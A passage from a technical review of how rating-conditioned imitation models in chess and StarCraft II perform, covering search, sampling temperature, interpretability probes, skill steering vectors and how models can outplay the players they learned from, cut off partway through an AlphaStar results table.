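Here $Q(s,a)$ is the search's value for move $a$ in position $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the network's original probabilities $p_\theta$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from those probabilities, which keeps the play human-like. The search adds no outside chess knowledge, because the forecasts come from the same human games as the moves.

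The fixed version takes 50 search steps for every move. The adaptive version sets the number of steps $N$ in proportion to $t$, the time in seconds that the model expects a person to spend on the move, using a constant $c$ chosen so that the average is also 50:

$$N = \lfloor c\,t \rfloor$$

Against 2500-rated players, fixed search raised the sampled version's level by 182 points and adaptive search raised it by 392, with the same average amount of computation. Against 1100-rated players, adaptive search added only 62 points. Search helped most at the level where people look ahead a lot, and it worked best when the model concentrated it on the positions that make people think. The model's level also still followed the rating it was given. Over the 1,400 points between the two groups, its level rose by 1,332 points with adaptive search and by 1,002 without search.

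Search also improved the prediction of strong players' moves. From 2300 upwards, Allie with adaptive search matched human moves more often than the network alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found the reverse with the original Maia, where even a short tree search cut accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of the difference may be because their models learned from weaker players. Allie's penalty for leaving human-like play may also explain some of it, since Zhang and colleagues regard the penalty as the key to keeping the search close to the network's predictions.

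Search and greedy play partly fix the same problem. Search lowers the probability of any move that leads to a bad position, including blunders that sampling would otherwise have picked by bad luck, so its 392-point gain probably includes some of the 124 points from greedy play. But greedy play removes sampling and still leaves the model about 240 points short, while adaptive search leaves no shortfall. Most likely, the network can't work out in one pass everything that strong players work out during a game, and sampling from its uncertain predictions then produces blunders.

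However, choosing moves in one pass does not set a fixed limit on strength. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a network with the same basic architecture as Maia-3, on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. Leela-CF, playing its first-choice move without search, earned a rating of 2374 in a tournament between networks. A network by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues credit with reaching grandmaster level without search, was rated 2299 on the same scale. Both ratings are specific to that tournament, so they are not comparable with Allie's 2136.

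Leela-CF learned from the results of a powerful search, including how much of the search went to each move in a position. Human games also record the results of calculation, but they show only one move per position, and the player may have miscalculated. Allie therefore seems to be limited by the combination of choosing moves in a single pass through the network and learning only from human moves. A rating label can't remove that limit if it only indicates whose moves to predict.

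### Maia-3 and the difference between prediction and strength

Maia-3 might play better than Allie at the top rating settings, because it predicts strong players' moves more accurately. According to *Introducing Maia-3* (ashtonanderson, 2026), its rating range of 600 to 2600 covers 99% of the skill spectrum. On the Allie test set, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search, 55.9% for Allie with search, and 52.0% for Maia-2.

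The gains over earlier searchless models grow with the rating, up to 5% for very strong play. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Weak players are inconsistent, so even an ideal model would often guess their moves wrong, and accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so a better network has more room to improve. Making the network larger helped several times more with strong play than with weak play.

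If Maia-3 predicts strong moves better because it does more of the calculation in one pass, it should also play better than Allie does without search. Monroe and colleagues see the result as a sign that their approach supports both humanlike play and mastery. They tested only how well Maia-3 predicts moves, though, and their figures for playing strength are for Leela-CF. Maia-3's accuracy also drops for ratings above 2600, and the researchers leave open whether a better model would avoid the drop or whether such players are harder to predict.

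Move-matching accuracy is a poor guide to strength. Adaptive search raised Allie's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but raised its level against 2500-rated players by 392 rating points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a similar mismatch in Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, when they limited how far ahead it could search. Its versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 matched human moves almost equally often, despite clear differences in strength. The depth-15 version matched at most 41% of moves, fewer than the much weaker Maia network for 1100-rated players.

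This is because every mismatch counts the same, whether the model chose an equally good move or left its queen open to capture. The test positions also come from human games, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In a real game, a bad move leads to a position that a strong player would rarely have reached, so the model has less relevant training data for choosing its next moves.

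An accuracy of 57.1% therefore can't be converted into a rating. Neither the Maia-3 paper nor the instructions for its code, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, gives the model's playing strength at any setting. There seems to be no published measurement for settings between 2600 and 5000. CSSLab's documentation for the model, *Maia3 79M*, describes the model as not intended for maximum playing strength, which may be why its developers published no such measurements.

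### How to test the settings above 2600

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. According to CSSLab, the released program already has separate settings for the model's own rating, its opponent's rating and temperature. A tester could set Maia-3's own rating to 1500, 2000, 2300 and 2600 to see how its playing strength rises within the training range, then continue to 2900, 3200, 3500 and 5000.

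The opponent's rating should stay at its true value throughout. The program also has a simpler setting that changes both ratings together, but at 3500 this would describe a game between two superhuman players, and either unfamiliar rating could be the cause of any odd result.

Each rating setting needs two runs, one at a temperature of 1 and one at 0, where the model always plays its most probable move. A higher rating might just make the model's probabilities more extreme, so that it samples fewer blunders while its first choice stays the same. Its playing strength would then rise at a temperature of 1 and stay the same at 0. If it also rises at 0, the model's first choices have improved.

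The opponents should be the same at every setting and strong enough to win a fair share of the games. For scores near 50%, 1,000 games per setting would measure the network's rating to within about 20 points. Most of those games could be against rated engines, which are easy to run, but some should be against people. The chessbenchllm developer expects language models to do worse against people than their engine-based ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. A chess network at an unfamiliar setting might also have such weaknesses.

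If play gets weaker at settings above 2600, a second test could distinguish reversion from exaggeration. The tester would record Maia-3's move probabilities at 1500, 2600 and 3500 for a few thousand positions and evaluate the moves with Stockfish. Under reversion, the probabilities at 3500 would move back towards the average for all ratings. Under exaggeration, they would continue in the direction of the change from 1500 to 2600, while Stockfish would rate the moves as worse. The test needs no opponents, and running it on all three main sizes of Maia-3 would show whether the result depends on the particular network.

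## What the rating setting changes inside a chess network

Researchers have examined what changes inside chess networks as the rating setting rises within the range of the training data. Their work is relevant to whether a higher rating makes a network more capable or only makes it use abilities it has at every setting. If it only makes the network use existing abilities, those abilities limit what a request for a 3500 rating can achieve.

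### Adding ability and releasing it

The network's weights are the same at every rating setting, so in the broadest sense a higher rating can't give it anything new. It is more useful to ask whether a higher rating releases an ability or adds one when the network gets a particular position wrong at 1200 and right at 2000. The network converts the board into a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer revises before the final layer turns it into move probabilities. The higher rating releases an ability if the state at 1200 already contains the information needed to find the better move, but that information has too little effect on the choice. It adds an ability if the network works out something at 2000 that it had not worked out at 1200.

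If a network detects the same threats at every setting, and the rating only controls how much those threats affect its choice of move, then raising the rating can't improve its play further once the threats have their full effect. That limit could still be above the strongest players in the data, because a network set to 2600 also imitates the blunders of 2600-rated players and may contain the information needed to avoid some of them. If raising the rating instead adds ability, there must also be a limit, because the number of layers is fixed, but the network's behaviour at lower settings doesn't reveal where it is.

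Maia-2's training gives some reason to expect release. The network uses one set of weights to predict the moves of players at every rating, and 1200-rated players sometimes save a threatened queen. To give that move a realistic probability, the network has to detect the threat even when the rating is set to 1200.

### What Maia-2 detects at low ratings

*Playing Dumb* tests this idea on 1.15 million positions from Lichess games. In each one, Maia-2's first choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at every setting from some higher one up. A move counts as a blunder if it reduces the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

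They read Maia-2's internal state with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a fact about the input, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king, from the network's internal state $\mathbf{z}$. A typical probe has one weight for each number in the state:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b)}}$$

If such a simple formula works on new positions, the state must contain the fact in an easily readable form. The researchers trained separate probes for 172 chess concepts at each of the 11 rating settings. Most concepts concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest include forks, pins and king safety.

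The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore detects a threatened piece about equally well whether it will save the piece or lose it.

Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. A separate component processes the board before the rating enters the network, so that component's output is the same at every setting, and the 172 concepts are all facts about the current board. Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 and found that its overall evaluation of a position did vary with the rating. The 172 concepts also leave out planning several moves ahead, which Allie probably lacked against 2500-rated players.

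A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a probe that recognised pins well in another chess network. Altering the network's state along the probe's direction changed its output, but control experiments made that change harder to interpret.

*Playing Dumb* therefore tried to make Maia-2 act on the information, first by retraining only the final layer, which has 8.2% of the weights, to choose the best move at every setting. Each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions got its own retrained version of this layer.

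They also tried steering, which means changing the network's internal state while it runs. To find what to change, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites part of the state as a combination of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. They multiplied the features most closely associated with a concept by a factor of 2 to 20, converted the result back into an internal state and let Maia-2 finish its computation. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 then chose the best move.

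| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

When the researchers retrained the final layer using only internal states from the highest setting, it still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The rule it learned for turning states into good moves at the top setting also works at the bottom, which is good evidence that the higher rating brings out an ability the network already has.

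However, each layer was retrained and tested only on positions in which the best move deals with that layer's concept, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece on e5. A layer could do well on those positions just by favouring captures on e5. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the unchanged network in every band except the lowest. The 82.8% therefore probably overstates how much ability could be released in ordinary play, where Maia-2's positions aren't sorted by concept and part of the skill is recognising which threat matters.

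The results also can't show whether Maia-2 could exceed its own highest setting. The target in every position was a move that Maia-2 already chooses at that setting, so both interventions could only bring the lower settings up to that level. The researchers excluded positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting, where it would have room to improve on its best play.

As a further test, someone could retrain Maia-2's final layer on some of those excluded positions and check whether it finds the best move in the others. Success would suggest that Maia-2 contains chess ability that even its highest rating setting doesn't use. But it would not show that a higher rating label could bring out that ability, because the retraining would use answers from a chess engine.

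### Deeper computation in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict moves in Lichess blitz games. It has no top rating category, so its internal computation could keep changing as the rating rises. Litman measured whether it does in the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, components that pass information between squares of the board.

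Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at every setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and recorded how much the network's score for a chosen move changed. The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time, the average depth of the computation is

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

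As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.52 layers deeper for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. In all these positions the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every setting, so the computation changed while the chosen move stayed the same. A change inside the network is therefore not enough to show that a higher rating adds ability.

A move computed in deeper layers isn't necessarily a better one. Litman found that blunders also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though they became less probable. Greater depth also doesn't mean that the network calculates for longer, since every move still takes a single pass. If a higher rating made Maia-3 look further ahead, the solutions to longer checkmate puzzles might be expected to shift more, but the solutions to mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles shifted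 by similar amounts relative to the best alternative moves.

The increases become much smaller towards the top of the range. These are some of Litman's measurements, in layers:

| Change in rating | Pawn forks | Bishop forks | Knight forks | Rook forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 to 800 | 0.146 | 0.108 | 0.169 | 0.111 |
| 1100 to 1200 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| 1600 to 1700 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
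| 2200 to 2300 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 2400 to 2500 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

If the rook figure stayed at 0.008 for each further 100 points, raising the rating from 2500 to 3500 would add only 0.08 layers. The computation for rook forks would then happen at nearly the same depth at both settings, which would fit saturation. But the trend may not continue. The steps in the bishop column shrank until about 1600, then grew again until 2300, and the rook steps could change in a similar way above 2500, where Litman's study stops.

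The average can also flatten while the rating continues to have just as much effect. Litman found that one head in layer 2 made a roughly constant contribution to forks at every setting. For knight forks, two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. As an invented example, suppose layer 2 always contributes 1 and layer 5 contributes $s$, with no other layers involved:

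$$D = \frac{2 + 5s}{1+s}$$

As $s$ rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, the average depth goes from 3.5 to 4, 4.25 and 4.4. The contribution of layer 5 grows by the same amount each time, but the average rises more slowly because it can never exceed 5. The flattening in Litman's data is therefore weak evidence that a request for 3500 would have little effect. It also doesn't show whether any effect would be extrapolation or exaggeration.

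The deeper heads contribute more as the rating rises, but they already contribute something at 700, so the rating may only amplify what they do rather than add ability. Removing a head also doesn't show what it computes. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman removed one head from the smallest Maia-3 at a setting of 2700, slightly above the model's stated range, and a knight fork stopped being the first choice in 62 of 100 positions, which suggested that the head detected forks. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* later showed that removing the head hardly affected pawn forks, and that much of its effect was to suppress pointless knight moves. Litman didn't compare the test at 2700 with lower settings.

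### A skill vector in Chess-GPT

A model can represent skill even without a rating input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained small language models, known as Chess-GPT, on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the next character of the move record and were never given the players' ratings.

Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same design. The trained model evidently learned to estimate skill from the moves, which helps it predict the player's next move.

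He then turned this estimate into a control. He averaged the model's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other to get a skill vector $\mathbf{v}$. Steering adds a multiple of it to the state:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ should produce stronger play and a negative one weaker play. For each case, Karvonen ran 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, whose rating he estimated at about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the model's score in each case.

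| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, adding the vector improved the larger model by only about 23 points in normal games, while subtracting it weakened the model by about 490. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Karvonen changed more layers when subtracting. The gain may also be slightly inflated, because he reported the best result from the strengths and layers he tried.

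In the random positions, the same formula gives a gain of about 230 points. Karvonen argues that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more weak play. His probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector recovered about half of the score lost to the random start, so it clearly released ability the model already had. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, his blog post on the experiments, leaves open whether the other half was not recovered because the model plays badly in strange positions or because the method is too crude.

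The small gain in normal games is more relevant to a request for 3500. Karvonen notes that the average training game was rated 1690, while his best model played at only about 1500. These numbers come from different rating scales, but if the comparison is roughly right, Chess-GPT was already predicting players stronger than itself. It would then have little unused ability for a request for better play to bring out. Allie may have had the same problem at 2500, since without search it played well below that rating.

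Larger values of $\alpha$ did not make Chess-GPT a master. When the vector was too strong, the model produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only strengths that kept more than 98% of moves legal. He did not publish scores across a range of strengths, so it's unclear whether play levelled off or got worse before the output became invalid. The strength that keeps moves legal may also depend on the stage of the game. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) found that edits to a chess model's internal state need to shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid.

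Above 3000, Allie's rating formula, like Karvonen's, adds a multiple of the difference between strong and weak. But Allie learned to respond to movement along this line, at least within the range of its training data, whereas Karvonen added his vector to a model that had never been trained with it. A rating label slightly above the training range should therefore be less likely to cause a breakdown than a strong skill vector, although a label far above it could have a similar effect.

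## A chess model that beat the players it learned from without any rating label

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small chess models without rating input, and two of them played well above the strongest players in their training data. The improvement came from lowering the temperature, so it provides a baseline for judging claims about rating labels.

### Three models with capped training data

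The researchers made three training sets from about a billion Lichess games played from January to October 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on each set and named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. Like Karvonen's Chess-GPT, the models learned from the text of game records without ratings and were not given a board or the rules. Each record includes the game's result, but only after the last move, so it can't act as a label.

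Each model played 300 games, 100 against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had first rated those levels on the Lichess scale by having them play several hundred games against the Maia bots. The ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, each uncertain by about 50 points. A ChessFormer that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. (The paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000.) These two models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

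The ratings at high temperatures are probably rough, because even the weakest opponent was too strong to measure them well. A 1000-rated player would score only about 4 points in 100 games against it. This doesn't weaken the main result much, because the models won a fair share of the games used to measure it.

The idea came from the original Maia. In *Transcendence*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Zhang and Malach (2024) explain that they had noticed the weakest Maia network playing at around 1500, although it was trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200. The ChessFormer study develops the Maia team's comparison with a committee into a theory.

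### Why the most probable move can beat every player

Suppose $k$ players supply the training moves, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a model that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

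Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a player or model $f$ earns for its moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define transcendence as a model earning more than the best of the players $f_i$ it learned from, or $R(\text{model}) > \max_i R(f_i)$.

Their Proposition 1 rules this out for plain sampling. Drawing a move from the average is the same as picking a player at random and copying that player's choice. The model's reward is therefore the average of the players' rewards, and an average can't be higher than its largest member:

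$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Lowering the temperature breaks this equality. In most programs, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability $p(y)$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players. According to Proposition 2, sampling beats the best player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the most probable move also beats that player.

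In an invented position with four possible moves, every player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. A model that samples from these probabilities also plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always chooses the most probable move plays the best one every time, which no player in the data comes close to doing.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases where the vote always succeeds. In Proposition 3, the data come from a single player who knows the best move but plays a random one with probability $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and there are 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 13%, and each of the others has 3%. In Proposition 4, each player is an expert in one kind of position and plays randomly everywhere else. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, the probabilities are again 13% and 3%, so the most probable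 move is the best one in every kind of position.

Both proofs assume unlimited data. With few examples, a model could easily rank a 3% move above the 13% one. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies nearly the same noisy expert as Proposition 3 and finds that plain imitation does well when the noise is low, but that a method that lets the learner act and get the expert's feedback does much better when the noise is high.

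Another limit of Proposition 1 is that it covers only single moves in a fixed set of positions, not whole games. Suppose a player must get two moves right to win a game. One player always gets the first right and the second wrong, and another does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A model that draws each move from either player with equal probability wins a quarter of the time. Plain sampling could therefore, in principle, outperform every player over whole games, though it did not do so for the ChessFormers.

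To find out where the gain came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The researchers conclude that lowering the temperature helps a lot in a few positions rather than a little in many. This is the pattern that would appear if it mainly removed occasional blunders.

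ChessFormer 1000 matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of its moves at the low temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Some of the moves that didn't match were surely good too, but the vote must have left many real mistakes.

### When players share a mistake

Now change the invented position so that the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but the other 60% all goes to one tempting blunder. The vote now picks the blunder every time:

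| Temperature | Best move chosen when the mistakes are scattered | Best move chosen when the mistakes are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the two cases look the same. Lowering the temperature makes the model better than every player in one case and worse than every player in the other. More games would not help in the second case, because they would only strengthen the evidence that the blunder is the usual move.

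Chess players do share mistakes. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. In those positions the committee makes the same mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maia networks matched human moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including large errors, so human blunders follow patterns that a model can learn.

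Recent tests of voting among language models show how much shared errors can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

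*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the loss for language models that judge other models' answers. Its ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$ gives the same figure:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Even the most accurate judges had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

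### Why the third model stayed at its cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Most 1500-rated players would then fail to see whatever separates them from 2000-rated players, so a vote among them can't supply it.

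As evidence, they measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, using normalised entropy:

$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. The value is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The researchers sampled a million games from each training set and kept positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 positions per set. Average entropy was highest with the cap at 1000 and lowest with the cap at 1500, as their explanation predicts. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement leaves out much of the game.

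Entropy also doesn't depend on which moves are good. Suppose the 40% move in the scattered version of the invented position is a blunder and the best move is one of the three at 20%. The entropy stays the same, but the vote always picks the blunder. The measurement therefore shows that weaker players' choices vary more, not that their mistakes cancel out.

Another possible explanation is that 1500 was close to the limit of these networks. All three ChessFormers ended up near that level despite their different caps. Their code was based on that of Chess-GPT, which reached about the same level even though it learned from stronger players' games. If a larger network trained on the same capped games went well past 1500, the data would not have been the obstacle.

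The theory also assumes that the training data include every player's choice in every position. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so the network has to apply what it learned from similar ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, show that a larger chess transformer can do this up to a point. They removed from its training data all positions with extra promoted pieces, such as a third white queen, or with two bishops on the same colour of square. On puzzles with such positions, it still matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the rate fell to 2%. This network learned from Stockfish's moves rather than people's, and the test doesn't measure whether it can outplay the player it learned from.

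### Keeping the effect of a label separate

A test of a label above the training range has to use the same temperature for every label, or gains from averaging out errors can be mistaken for extrapolation. If a tester samples moves at a label of 2600 but always plays the most probable move at 3500, any gain may come entirely from the change in sampling. Always playing the most probable move was enough to make Allie stronger, and ChessFormer 1000 exceeded the rating cap on its training data by about 450 points without a label.

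The tester should also compare the model with its own play at the highest label it saw in training, rather than with the best players in the data. Averaging out those players' errors might already let the model beat them at that label.

The ChessFormers are an imperfect control because a model can estimate skill without a label, as Karvonen found. At a low temperature, ChessFormer makes fewer mistakes, so the game may resemble those of the stronger players in its data, which would lead it to predict stronger moves. This could raise its play towards the cap, but exceeding it would still require something else, such as averaging.

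Lower temperatures also help outside chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that language models of various sizes answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures, but in that test they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data. They made that comparison in a small artificial task, where five noisy labellers sorted points into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the labellers disagreed a lot and the temperature was low.

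### Combining what different people know

Error-averaging is limited because the vote can only choose a move that some of the players would have made. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already distinguished between beating the best person on average and beating whoever is best on each question. He argues that reducing noise and combining expertise can achieve the first, but that the second needs something more, such as filling in gaps between what different people know.

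*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three ways for a model to outdo its sources. The researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, and simulated experts who wrote about it. Because the names were fictional, the language models they trained could not have learned the facts beforehand.

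The first way, skill denoising, is the averaging seen in chess. When 100 experts each got 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' at temperature 1.

Skill selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the model can beat both under plain sampling only if

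$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's reward on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that text on $x$ came from expert $a$. Imagine a lawyer who is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, and a cryptographer who is the reverse. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from that text is right 90% of the time on both, while each expert averages 50%. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that both write equally often on everything.

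Selection fails if the people who write most about a subject know least about it, which Cunningham suspects is true of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, the experts tended to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

The remaining way, skill generalisation, comes closest to Cunningham's harder standard, because no single expert knows the answer. For example, a question might ask what award a film's writer won, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows what award that writer won. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know, a billion-parameter model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%.

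When the model first named the intermediate person, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, since each step now requires only one expert's knowledge. Their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, which would presumably include a chess idea unknown to every player in the data.

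## Rating labels in Go and StarCraft II

The chess model Allie played about 350 points below a rating label of 2500 until its developers added search. StarCraft II and Go also have imitation networks that take a player's rating or rank as an input, so they can help show whether this shortfall is specific to chess. There seems to be no published test of either network above its training range, so the evidence is about how well a network plays when asked for the best play in its data.

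### AlphaStar before it learned by playing

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. The game's publisher, Blizzard, gives every player a matchmaking rating (MMR), which resembles an Elo rating and runs from about 0 to 7000.

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest of StarCraft II's seven leagues. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues began AlphaStar's training by having networks imitate human players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). They trained one network for each of the game's three races (the factions a player can choose) on 971,000 replays by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. They then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further, on 16,000 games won by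 players rated above 6200.

The last players these networks learned to imitate were therefore among the best in the world. On Blizzard's public ladder, the networks averaged a rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players but near the bottom of the range of ratings in their training data. Roughly three-quarters of the players strong enough to be in that data were rated higher.

The probability that a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$ is, in Blizzard's model,

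$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 3,699 against 6200 this gives $\Phi(-4.4)$, or about one win in 200,000 games. Nobody should trust the formula that far out, but Allie still scored 11% against players at the level of its label. Each network played only 30 ladder games, so each rating has a standard error of very roughly 130 points, which is small beside a gap of 2,500.

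The agents did better against the built-in computer opponents. Fine-tuning raised the win rate against the "Elite" bot from 87% to 96% in one match-up, and DeepMind (2019) had reported 95% for an earlier imitation agent. But DeepMind put that bot at around gold level, only the third league from the bottom.

### How much the rating input helped

The 2019 paper's summary of the network's inputs doesn't include the player's rating, and the full list is in a supplementary file. The clearest account of how the rating was used is in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which used an improved version of the network. The network received the rating of the player whose actions it had to predict during training. When the agent played, the researchers set the rating to its highest value so that it would play its best.

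They trained their agents on 1.4 million games, again by players rated above 3500. They measured both these agents and the 2019 agents on an Elo scale that puts a built-in bot at 1000.

| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the highest rating requested | 1380 | 88% |
| The same, fine-tuned on wins above 6200 | 1485 | 95% |
| Imitation with a learned forecast of the game | 1425 | 92% |
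| The same, with search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar after imitation and fine-tuning (2019) | 1545 | 94% |
| AlphaStar after reinforcement learning (2019) | 2968 | 100% |

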